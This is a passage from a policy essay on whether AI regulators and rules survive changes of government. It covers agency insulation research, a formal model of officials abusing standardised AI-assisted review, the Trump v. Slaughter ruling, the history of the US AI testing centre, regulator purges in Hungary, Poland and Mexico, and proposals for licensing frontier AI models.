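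An agency's design seems to affect how long it lasts. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, examined devices that Congress uses to limit the president's control over an agency. Agencies that Congress created by statute lasted about 1.6 times as long as those that the executive created, other things being equal. Agencies whose appointees had to include members of both parties lasted about three times as long as those without this requirement. Regulatory agencies had an estimated 48% chance of surviving fifty years, compared with about 25% for others. Fixed terms for the people in charge, probably the best-known protection, had a smaller and statistically weak effect. Boards and commissions without such protections did not last as long as agencies under a single head.

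Lewis's explanation is that insulated agencies stay close to what Congress wants, and Congress's views change more slowly than those of successive presidents. Lewis assumes this closeness because no measure of policy exists for hundreds of agencies. Insulation may instead simply make agencies harder to close. If Lewis is right, a well-insulated AI regulator would still be in danger once Congress turned against it.

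The study also tracks whether agencies survive, not whether their functions do. When Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining duties to a new board in the Department of Transportation. Four narcotics agencies "ended" when the government merged their work into the Drug Enforcement Administration, which strengthened narcotics policy. A count of closures would also miss a change of control at an agency that stays open. Lewis cites research by Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast, who found that a president typically needed only about two years of new appointments to gain control of the National Labor Relations Board, whose members serve fixed terms.

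### Building a rule to outlast its authors

Terry Moe's essay *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) attributes much of the odd design of American agencies to politicians' knowledge that they may lose office. As Lewis summarises the argument, interest groups value a law less if they expect the next majority to reverse it, so the coalition in power tries to lock in its victory by writing detailed statutes, fixing terms of office and requiring a balance of parties on boards.

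Moe also stressed the drawbacks. A group that trusted future governments would let its agency use judgement, but a group that fears them limits the agency's discretion so that an enemy cannot use it either. Opponents also take part in the bargaining, and they ask for hearings, appeals and reviews that slow the agency down. No one would have designed the resulting agency for the job. An AI law written this way might fix its computing threshold in the statute to stop a hostile regulator from raising it. The threshold might then become outdated because a friendly regulator could not lower it.

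Lewis points out that a coalition insulates its agency because it expects to lose an election, but the winners of that election can pass a new law that removes the insulation. Insulation therefore works only where passing laws is difficult, which is usually true in the United States but not in a parliamentary system with a single-party majority. De Figueiredo (2000) adds that when election results are fairly predictable, only the group that is unlikely to win insulates its agencies. A party confident of holding the presidency would rather leave an AI agency flexible, but that flexibility would help its opponents if it lost.

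Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller's *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (1994) examines the same problem from the investors' side, comparing telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. A telephone company cannot take back the cables it has laid, so a government can promise good prices to attract the investment and force them down afterwards. Companies therefore want a credible commitment, a promise they can rely on because it would be hard or damaging to break. Levy and Spiller found that very different regulatory systems could provide one, as long as each limited the regulator's discretion, was hard to change, and had an institution able to enforce both restraints. Jamaica, where domestic politics was volatile, wrote a guaranteed rate of return into the company's licence, and the final court of appeal was the Privy Council in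 London.

That example is encouraging for AI governance because it shows a small country relying on an enforcer outside its own politics. But the comparison has a serious weakness, because telephone regulation protected a company from its government, while a safety rule protects the public from companies. The telephone company had lawyers, money and every reason to sue when the government broke its commitments. If a government stops enforcing a safety rule, the people who lose protection are scattered and may not know it, while the companies, which are best placed to hold the state to its commitments, benefit and so have the least interest in doing so.

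Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows American reforms after they became law and finds that the lasting ones changed which groups existed and what they had invested. When Congress deregulated air travel in 1978, it also provided for the abolition of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had set fares and routes. Airlines that wanted their protection back had no office to lobby, and new carriers had built businesses on open competition. The tax reform of 1986 closed many loopholes but left the congressional committees and the lobbyists in place, and Congress opened new loopholes in the following years.

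An AI rule could gain defenders among the businesses that benefit from it. Audit firms would want to keep their clients, and developers that had already paid to comply would want newcomers to bear the same expense. California's requirement that companies publish safety plans creates some of this support, though complying probably costs too little to create much. Such defenders care more about the rule's survival than its purpose. An audit firm has reason to defend mandatory audits but little reason to defend strict ones, and a large developer may support a licence mainly because a small rival cannot afford it. In that case, the rule would be more likely to stay in law even as it became less useful for safety.

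### A model of abuse within the rules

Insulation and organised defenders mostly protect a rule from repeal. They do less to stop a successor from keeping the rule and using it for other purposes. Andrew Peterson's *AI Governance under Political Turnover* gives a formal account of this danger. The paper concerns governments' own use of AI for administrative tasks such as drafting decisions and checking cases, so applying it to the regulation of AI developers is an inference.

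The model has three stages. In the first, legislators and agencies set safeguards, which change slowly. In the second, governments under pressure to cut costs decide how much official work to put through AI-assisted review and how standardised to make that review. In the third, a successor, who may be an ordinary democrat or an autocrat, inherits the system. The failure probabilities below apply only if the successor is an autocrat.

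The review process passes or flags each official action. When an action is neither clearly legal nor clearly illegal, an autocrat can draft it, see whether the system flags it, and reword and resubmit it until it passes. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has a 1% chance of both passing review and staying in place long enough to weaken a check on power. If an office allows 20 attempts, the autocrat has an 18% chance of at least one success. With ten such offices, the chance rises to 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. Standardisation also helps the autocrat, because a wording that works once will probably work again elsewhere.

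For most of its results the model uses a simpler formula. The probability that abuse within the rules succeeds is

1 − exp(−(*m* + *e·x·s*)).

Here *m* is baseline exposure, the risk that exists without any standardised process. The variable *e* (not the mathematical constant) is how easy the process is to exploit, *x* is its scale and *s* is how standardised it is. Both *x* and *s* run from 0 to 1. Because they are multiplied, a large but inconsistent process adds little exposure, and so does a highly standardised but tiny one.

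The autocrat can also simply break the law in the open. That attempt succeeds with probability *F*₀, which falls as *s* rises, since good records make violations easier to detect and reverse. Democratic failure occurs if either kind of abuse succeeds. Treating the two as independent, the chance of total failure is

1 − (1 − *F*₀) · exp(−(*m* + *e·x·s*)).

The paper does not estimate these quantities, so the following values are only illustrative: *m* = 0.05, *e* = 0.5, *x* = 0.8 and *F*₀ = 0.3 · exp(−3*s*).

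| Standardisation (*s*) | Open abuse succeeds | Abuse within the rules succeeds | Total failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

With no standardisation, the main danger is open lawbreaking. Early standardisation removes much of that danger and adds only a little exposure, so total failure falls. The two effects balance where 0.4 = 1.02 · exp(−3*s*), which gives *s* ≈ 0.31. Beyond that point, little open abuse is left to deter, but each further step still makes the process easier to learn. Above about 0.83, the state is worse off than with no standardisation.

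A government could instead set a limit on the risk it will tolerate. To keep the chance of abuse within the rules below 20%, it would have to keep *m* + *e·x·s* below −ln(0.8), or about 0.22. With these values, a fully standardised process could handle up to about 35% of official decisions, and a half-standardised one up to about 69%.

Keeping a large process only half standardised may be impractical, however. Human reviewers can examine only so many borderline cases, so a government that expands the system has to define borderline more narrowly and standardise more. Pressure to save money therefore increases both scale and standardisation, possibly before anyone has strengthened the safeguards. When the pressure ends, later governments find the system expensive to rebuild and repair only part of it. The European postponement involved a broadly similar mismatch, since the standards and bodies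 needed to apply the law were not ready in time for its deadlines, but there the legislature chose to wait.

To lower *e*, the paper proposes safeguards that limit how many versions of an action officials may submit, separate the people who run the review from those who carry out policy, and give courts or other bodies the power to reverse bad decisions quickly. If these measures halved *e* to 0.25 in the example, the lowest achievable failure would drop from 0.26 to 0.20, and even full standardisation would give 0.23, which is better than the best result without the safeguards. The paper therefore does not recommend scrapping records or audits. It distinguishes auditability, which helps overseers see what happened, from the standardisation that lets insiders predict what will pass. Auditability always lowers the risk in the model, but reforms usually increase both at once.

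### How far the assumptions hold

The best level of standardisation depends on how often open abuse succeeds at first and how quickly records deter it. If *F*₀ were 0.3 · exp(−*s*), a slower decline, the best level would fall from 0.31 to about 0.05, and nearly all standardisation would be harmful. If open abuse had an 80% chance of success at first and declined at the original speed, the best level would rise to about 0.64. A state with weak courts and a habit of ignoring the law therefore has more to gain from standard procedures than one where blatant violations already fail. It is plausible that early gains are larger than later ones, as the curve assumes, but no one has measured this.

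The model also assumes that standardisation leaves the contested zone mostly intact, but clearer rules might close it. If full standardisation removed 90% of the opportunities for abuse within the rules, total failure at *s* = 1 would be 0.10 rather than 0.37, and the warning would largely disappear. The paper works through this case in an appendix and acknowledges that the reversal can vanish. Mahoney and Thelen would doubt that rules can become this clear, since they regard ambiguity as a permanent feature of rules, however formal. How much ambiguity remains probably depends on the subject, because a rule about the number of chips in a building can be nearly unambiguous while a rule about "unreasonable risk" cannot.

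The formula assumes, for simplicity, that the two kinds of abuse are independent. An autocrat who fills the courts by lawful means will then find open lawbreaking easier, so the danger may be higher than the formula gives. Agencies that share software may also share weaknesses, and a trick that works in one would spread to others. But an autocrat who can get what he wants through one kind of abuse may not bother with the other. The formula also omits officials who refuse orders or leak documents. Peterson counts the loss of that resistance as one of the main dangers of automation, but a more automated state might also leave better evidence for prosecutors.

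The paper predicts that after a change of government, officials in agencies with broad, standardised automated processes will more often push through contested actions that pass formal review. Testing this would require records from many agencies before and after such a change. Until someone does this, the model shows that the danger is logically possible but not how common it is.

Applying the model to the regulation of developers requires further assumptions. If a licensing office used standard tests and standard grounds for refusal, a hostile minister could learn which grounds to misuse. For example, if the courts had always upheld refusals on grounds of cybersecurity, the minister could use that ground against a company whose owner funds the opposition. But the office would handle few cases, since CSIS knew of only about eighteen models above the European threshold in May 2026. The minister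 would have few attempts, and each would involve a rich company with good lawyers. If the scale in the worked example falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the best level of standardisation rises to about 0.74. Fixed criteria therefore look safer than discretion for rules on a handful of frontier developers. The case for them is weaker in a system that checks every buyer of advanced chips or every customer of a cloud company, where the government makes many small decisions and most of the people affected cannot afford to sue.

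## The independence of regulators

A minister can turn a licensing office against a critic only if its officials cooperate or the minister can replace them. Agency independence means that regulators are protected from dismissal or orders by politicians. It can exist in law, through statutory or constitutional guarantees, and in practice, when officials decide cases on the evidence without taking instructions or fearing for their jobs.

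Research on older regulators suggests that legal independence and independence in practice are only loosely connected. Martino Maggetti's *De Facto Independence after Delegation* (2007) compared regulators in western Europe and found that legal guarantees were neither necessary nor sufficient for independent behaviour. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks* (1992), by Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti, found that strong legal guarantees went with low inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones, where a better guide to inflation was how often the government replaced the central bank's governor.

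Hungary's Media Council, which licenses broadcasters, was independent in law but not in practice. Its members serve nine-year terms, but in 2010 parliament filled every seat with candidates of the governing party, Fidesz. In 2021 Klubrádió, a station critical of the government, went off the air because the council refused to renew its licence. The American government's AI testing centre was closer to the opposite. No statute protected it, but it kept testing models and publishing results after the presidency changed hands in 2025, until officials told it to stop.

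### How a statute protects a regulator

The usual American model is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Its five commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party, as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) explains. The FTC's statute let the president dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

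Staggered terms delay political control without preventing it. On a commission with five seats and seven-year terms, an average of just under three seats fall vacant in a four-year presidency, so a president can normally appoint a majority only towards the end of a first term. The seven governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, serve fourteen-year terms, so only two seats fall vacant in the same period. These figures assume that nobody resigns early, but many people do.

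A fixed term does little to protect a regulator's independence unless the law also limits dismissal. If the president can dismiss a commissioner for any reason, a seven-year term only limits how long the commissioner can serve. A law that requires cause for dismissal also gives a dismissed official grounds to sue, and the government then has to defend its reasons in court.

A regulator with its own source of money does not have to ask a hostile legislature for funds each year. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, draws its budget from the Federal Reserve in amounts that its director requests. But this arrangement does not protect the bureau from its own head. In February 2025 the acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no more money for the time being.

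Mixed-party boards work mainly by making decisions more visible. Minority-party members can't outvote the majority, but they can read the files, vote against a decision and publish their reasons, so a waiver for a favoured company is harder to hide. The board loses this benefit once a president dismisses them. The National Law Review reports that the FTC has only two members left, both from the president's party.

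### Trump v. Slaughter and Trump v. Cook

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and a district court ordered the government to reinstate her. The court relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld the rule that a president can remove FTC commissioners only for cause.

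The Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who can answer for it only if he can remove the people who use it on his behalf. The 1935 Court had avoided this conclusion by calling the FTC's work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Roberts rejected those categories, writing that an agency uses executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties. The FTC does so when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings and sues them in federal court.

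On the same day, the Court protected the Federal Reserve by five votes to four in *Trump v. Cook*. Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook, one of the bank's governors, in August 2025, alleging that she might have made false statements on mortgage documents. According to a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss, the Court refused to let him remove her while her lawsuit continued because he had not given her an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. It also held that "cause" must mean unfitness for the post, so wanting a more agreeable replacement does not qualify. On the constitutional question, Roberts treated the Federal Reserve as a successor to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had placed outside full presidential control.

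Cook has not yet won her case, and the ruling leaves her in office while the litigation continues (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). But the majority's account of the Federal Reserve's history will probably protect its governors as long as those five justices remain in agreement.

### Accountability and expertise

Supporters of the ruling argue that someone has to answer for government power. If an independent commission bans a useful AI model or approves a dangerous one, voters cannot remove the commissioners, and the president can truthfully say that the decision was someone else's. Roberts added that an agency free of the president is still subject to politics, because it tends to depend more on the members of Congress who control its budget and hold hearings on it. To support this, he quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now a justice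 and one of the dissenters.

Independent agencies can also abuse their power. In *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, the Pacific Legal Foundation, which litigates against regulation, describes how the Consumer Product Safety Commission pursued Leachco, a small Oklahoma company, for four years. The commission's own administrative judge ruled for the company. The commission then set aside the ruling so that other companies could not rely on it, and dropped the case. A president might have stopped this, but the example equally supports giving companies quick access to an outside court.

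Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent defends Congress's choice to leave some decisions to people who have technical knowledge and don't have to please a party. According to the ABA Journal, she listed agencies that now face disruption, including those that regulate broadcasting and the stock market. She also argued that 140 years of practice supported Congress, and she asked why monetary policy should be the only subject exempt from the rule. Roberts's answer relies on history, which explains how the central bank became separate but does little to show why other technical subjects need less protection.

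Accountability to the president works best when voters can judge what the president has done. Voters can see that petrol costs more, but very few can tell whether a laboratory softened a finding about a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, and a serious accident might come years after the official who softened it had left. The electoral check is therefore weaker for AI safety than Roberts assumes, at least until the findings are public. The argument against independence is stronger for decisions about values, such as how much risk to accept in exchange for medical progress. An elected government should make those decisions, since scientists have no special authority over them.

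Some commentators expect the ruling to make little practical difference. MacCarthy (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided*, argues that it is wrong but will have limited effect. The law firm Weil's *Same as the Old Boss* notes that the White House already had strong influence over the FTC's priorities, and that protection from removal may mainly have given members of the party out of power a voice. AI policy is a recent example of that influence. According to the legal-affairs publication Lawfare, the FTC has asserted that its general consumer-protection statute could displace some state AI laws, a position that closely follows the administration's agenda.

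### What Congress can still build

Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, concludes that the decision rules out one of the most popular proposals for AI governance. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an "independent oversight body" license advanced models, and industry leaders repeatedly endorsed the idea before Congress. A body that grants licences, makes binding rules and fines developers would clearly use executive power as Roberts defines it. Congress could still create such a body, but the president could dismiss its leaders at will.

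Older AI proposals that rely on such a body now call for an independence that American law does not allow. When the Court has found a removal restriction unconstitutional in earlier cases, it has usually struck out the restriction and left the rest of the statute in force. Roberts recalled this practice in a footnote, although the question was not before the Court. If Congress passed a licensing law expecting an independent commission to run it, a later ruling against the commission's independence would probably leave the licensing power in place and give the president control of it. Justice Neil Gorsuch raised a similar concern about existing agencies, whose large powers Congress might never have granted had it known the president would control them. He also noted that Congress would probably need enough votes to override a veto to take those powers back.

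Drafters could write the law so that the licensing power ends if a court removes the legal protection for the commission's independence. This would stop a president from inheriting a strong power without its safeguard, but it would also leave the country without a licensing rule as soon as the court ruled. The choice depends on whether drafters worry more about political favouritism or unregulated models.

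The ruling leaves more room for a body that only tests models and reports what it finds. Roberts wrote that not every office Congress creates carries executive power, and he cited an earlier case that distinguished "investigative and informative" powers from the power to sue. Gibson Dunn reads the opinion as leaving open whether officials of the legislative branch can keep their protection. A laboratory that reports to Congress, as the Office of Technology Assessment once did, therefore has a reasonable chance of surviving a challenge. It could not halt a release, and it would probably have to rely on developers' consent or another agency's orders to obtain unreleased models. Congress could also send disputes over licences to a specialised court, but the Supreme Court left open whether judges of bodies such as the Tax Court can keep their protection.

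Congress can also make it harder for the agency to act without broad agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members for any decision, and supermajority votes as ways to do this. On a board of three members from one party and two from the other, a rule that four must agree would give the minority a veto. These procedures would make it harder for a president to use a licence against a critic's company, but each also makes it easier for the agency to do nothing. A president who opposes AI regulation could dismiss the minority members and leave the seats empty, so that the agency lacks a quorum and cannot make decisions. The service warns that such rules may prevent an agency from acting quickly, or at all.

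### The American AI testing centre

The ruling had no direct effect on the body that tests frontier models for the United States government, because that body never had legal independence. The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement standards. In 2024 the institute signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models. Its responsibilities are still not written into law, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

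In February 2025 the Trump administration planned to dismiss many of the institute's staff as part of mass firings of probationary employees, who had recently started their jobs. Axios noted that most of the institute's staff were on probation because it was so new, so it was unclear whether the administration was targeting their work or only firing the people who were easiest to dismiss. The week before, Vice President JD Vance had said in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

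That June the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The centre kept testing under its new name and more industry-friendly mandate. It published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and another in May 2026. It also reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that month (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

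CAISI's leadership was already unstable. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, lost the director's job four days after starting. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was in open dispute. The Commerce Department said only that it had decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still completing the hiring process. It chose Chris Fall instead, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term.

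In June officials told the centre to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes this as a pause while agencies carried out the executive order of 2 June. That order gave classified testing of models' hacking abilities to security agencies, and it came as officials worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The White House described its AI policy as a "whole-of-government effort". A serious argument for some secrecy is that a detailed report on which model breaks into computers best is useful to attackers.

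Criticism came from within the president's own party when Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote on 26 June to the two White House officials responsible. Budd (2026) supported the administration's work on cybersecurity but asked it to let the centre continue its mission and, as far as possible, publish its research. His reasons were that published tests had exposed security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, warned American businesses away from them, and helped other researchers and AI companies. These reasons had little to do with agency independence, but they led a Republican senator to defend the centre, which probably protected it better than an appeal to neutral expertise would have.

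The halt was partial. In July the centre and its British counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, finding that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. But in August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained that the centre had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Khanna (2026) pointed out that the administration's own AI plan had told the centre to study these and to publish where appropriate. Security concerns explain this gap less well than silence about hacking, because a report that a chatbot repeats Communist Party positions gives little help to an attacker.

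Fall resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department said the appointment was always meant to be temporary (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head, becoming the third person in charge since April. This is a poor record by the test Cukierman and colleagues used for central banks.

On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The centre soon became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White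 House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier, so the president's staff were helping to run it well before the move.

In November the Associated Press reported that the administration had asked staff at the US AI safety centre to report informally to a White House office. The article, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two unnamed former officials. It also gives the centre's budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others expect the president's attention to bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. They may be right, since the centre can do little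 for safety if nobody in power listens to it. Still, if the White House overrules a finding, outsiders may never learn of it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to give the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project key documents about its voluntary testing scheme, despite an agreement reached in September after a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

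None of these changes needed a vote in Congress, and apparently none broke a law. Several would have been harder to make if a statute had established the centre and required it to publish its findings within a set time, with a narrow exception for dangerous details. *Slaughter* does not forbid such a statute, because it concerns who can dismiss officials and leaves Congress free to tell an agency what it must do.

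### Hungary, Poland and Mexico

Governments elsewhere have removed or bypassed regulators that had much stronger legal protection. In Hungary, András Jóri began a six-year term as data protection commissioner in 2008, supervising how public bodies and companies handled personal data. When a new constitution took effect on 1 January 2012, the government replaced his office with a new authority and chose someone else to lead it. This ended Jóri's term almost three years early, without the government formally dismissing him for anything he had done.

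The European Commission took Hungary to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in April 2014, in case C-288/12, that Hungary had broken EU law by ending its data protection supervisor's term early. The data protection directive then in force required supervisory authorities to act with "complete independence" but did not mention early removal. The judges reasoned that an official who could lose office early might make decisions to please the government. They held that a state may reorganise its regulators but must let the person in office finish the term unless there are legal grounds for ending it early.

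From 2015 Poland's Law and Justice government used ordinary legislation against a wide range of public bodies. A law of December 2015 ended open competitions for senior civil service posts and put about 1,600 jobs at risk. In 2016 parliament set up a National Media Council to choose the heads of public broadcasters, taking that power from the broadcasting council named in the constitution. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled that year that excluding the older council was unconstitutional, but the new council kept making appointments. In 2020 a clause the government added to a pandemic relief package ended the term of the telecoms regulator's president, Marcin Cichy, more than a year early.

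Donald Tusk's government struggled to undo these changes. In December 2023 its culture minister used the state's rights as owner to replace the management of the public broadcasters, and then put the companies into liquidation. Some opponents of the previous government doubted that this was lawful. Hungary's Media Council could pose a similar problem for a new government, since the chair who took office in 2021 was due to serve until 2030.

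Mexico had given several regulators the strongest legal protection by writing their autonomy into its constitution. These included INAI, which protected personal data and ruled on the public's requests for government documents, and the Federal Telecommunications Institute, which regulated a market that one company had long dominated. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador argued that such bodies were expensive, duplicated the work of ministries and served private interests.

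INAI stopped functioning before it lost its legal status. It needed five of its seven commissioners to hold a meeting, and from April 2023 it had only four, because the president had vetoed two appointments and the Senate did not fill the vacancies. Thousands of appeals waited until August, when the Mexican Supreme Court let the four commissioners meet. An AI agency protected by a quorum rule would be open to the same tactic. A safer rule would let sitting members act after a vacancy has lasted a few months, or keep a commissioner in office until a successor arrives.

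In 2024 the governing party and its allies won enough seats to change the constitution, and in December they abolished both bodies along with several others. INAI's work went to the anti-corruption ministry, so a part of the executive now rules on requests for the executive's own documents. Telecoms regulation went to a new commission under the president's digital agency. Because the constitution protected the two bodies, the party needed a larger majority to abolish them, but once it had one, the change was as lawful as the original guarantee. The trade agreement with the United States and Canada requires a telecoms regulator that is independent of the companies it supervises, but it offers much less protection against control by a president.

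### What outside courts can repair

The EU Court's decision on Hungary came 27 months after Jóri's removal, too late to restore him. Less than six months of his original term remained. The government paid him compensation, and his successor kept the post. In 2012 the Court also ruled against a Hungarian law that had suddenly lowered judges' retirement age from 70 to 62, but by then others had filled many of the senior positions, and few of the judges returned to them.

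Faster court action had a better result in Poland. When the country lowered the retirement age for its Supreme Court judges in 2018, the European Commission asked the EU Court of Justice for an emergency order. The court granted one within weeks, and parliament reinstated the judges before the end of the year. The government chose to obey, but it was under pressure to do so while the posts could still be restored. An outside court can probably keep the head of a regulator in office if it acts before a successor has settled in. It is much less able to bring back experienced staff who have left or restore a habit of frank advice.

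The precedents also cover more than dismissals. In a 2012 case against Austria, the Court found that a data protection authority lacked complete independence partly because its office was integrated into the Federal Chancellery and the chancellor could demand information about its work. An informal reporting line like the one the Associated Press described in Washington would almost certainly fall short of that standard.

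The EU's AI Act gives most of the national authorities that will enforce it weaker guarantees of independence than EU data protection law gives data protection authorities. They must act "independently, impartially and without bias" and have adequate money, staff and expertise, and governments must report on those resources every two years. But the article that creates this duty does not mention complete independence, ban ministers from giving instructions or restrict dismissal. Data protection law now does all three explicitly. The AI Act requires similar protection only for authorities that supervise high-risk AI in sensitive areas such as policing, migration and the courts.

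If a government removed the head of an ordinary AI authority halfway through a term, the Commission could still argue from the Hungarian case. The judges found that a general phrase protected against early removal, and they might do so again. The government would reply that the lawmakers knew how to write "complete independence" and chose not to. The outcome is uncertain, and several generations of AI models would be released during a case as long as Jóri's. Underfunding the authority would be even harder to challenge. The reports every two years would show the cuts, but the Commission would have to prove that the budget was inadequate, which is a matter of degree, whereas an early dismissal is easy to establish.

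Supervision of the largest general-purpose models is less exposed to this risk because the European AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises their developers directly. No single national government can dismiss the office's staff or cut its budget. But the office is not an independent regulator, since it answers to the commissioners, who also negotiate trade with Washington and promote European industry. A change of priorities at the top of the Commission could therefore stop the EU's supervision of frontier AI without breaching the independence duty.

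## Licensing of AI models

Under the EU's AI Act, a company can release a large general-purpose model without permission, and the European AI Office can act against it afterwards. Licensing requires permission before release, so an official can block a model either by refusing the application or by not acting on it. Licensing is therefore the most direct way to keep a dangerous model from the public, but it also lets a government obstruct a company it dislikes.

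### How a licence works

A licensing scheme has four parts: a threshold that determines which models need permission, a test, a decision, and an appeal process for developers. The table compares *Frontier AI Regulation*, the 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, with the framework that Anthropic published in June 2026.

| Step | The 2023 proposal | The 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Possibly any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations, if the developer also has over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research |
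| Test | Assessments of dangerous abilities and of how controllable the model is, with outside experts | The developer's own tests for four named risks, then an independent evaluator's review |
| Decision | A regulator permits release, and perhaps training | Release needs no permission, but an agency can seek to block a model after a listed violation |
| Appeal | The licensing section describes none | Fast court review, and in one option the agency can act only by suing |

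Under the 2023 proposal by Anderljung and colleagues, a developer would keep its licence only while it met the safety standards. Test results would determine which of four outcomes applied to a model, from no extra limits to keeping it off the market and perhaps deleting it. A separate licence for training could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new run. Anderljung and colleagues noted that the United States already requires a special certificate for test flights of experimental aircraft and registers most people who hold dangerous pathogens. They wanted governments to develop standards first, because rules written too early could lock in the wrong requirements.

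Anthropic's version would give an agency the power to block models rather than license them. It covers biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that speeds up any of these. The agency could act if a developer had not published the required documents, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Remedies range from fines to a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the problem, and in extreme cases limits on models already in use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares the scheme to aviation safety regulation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published the same month.

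If a government severely underfunds the agency, then under a true licence either releases stop or officials approve applications they have not read, whereas under Anthropic's scheme every release goes ahead.

### What the two texts provide against political abuse

*Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, acknowledges that licensing has "real potential for abuse at the hand of narrow political interests" and by authoritarian regimes. It leaves open where the regulator should sit, what checks it needs, and how few powers would be enough. By the three-way test, the paper names its most important assumption, since it describes regulation as moving power to "governments who are accountable to the public". Its section on licensing does not discuss courts or what happens when that accountability ends. The only failure the section provides for is capture by industry, for which it suggests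 remedies such as a waiting period before former regulators can work for the companies they supervised.

Anthropic's framework goes further. Under a passage headed "Safeguards against overreach", the agency could act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk. It would have to treat models of equal ability alike, and no developer could be "advantaged or disadvantaged on grounds unrelated to the model's evaluation record" or its abilities in the four risk areas. The text therefore names courts and guards against a hostile agency. But it offers these safeguards as options that policymakers can mix and match, so a legislature could adopt the power to block models without the lawsuit requirement. The framework also limits only the authority it would create, and would not stop an official from using an older law to the same end.

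Amodei's writing reflects more worry about the state than the framework does. He writes that AI may soon be too powerful to be "fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and he proposes that anyone facing adverse government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. The framework would not give a developer that right in a dispute over a model.

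### The argument from abuse

The case against licensing on political grounds has four premises:

1. Licensing gives officials discretion over which models people may use.
2. Some later government will misuse that discretion.
3. The licence gives government a power it would otherwise lack.
4. The harm from misuse exceeds the safety gained.

If all four hold, a country should not adopt licensing even if its present government would run it well. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made much of this argument in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* in March 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Michael Gregory, a philosopher at Clemson University, reached a similar conclusion from the study of authoritarian government. In *From oversight to coercion* (2026), Gregory argued that authoritarian governments use rules meant to restrain companies to force them to obey.

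### How much discretion officials would have

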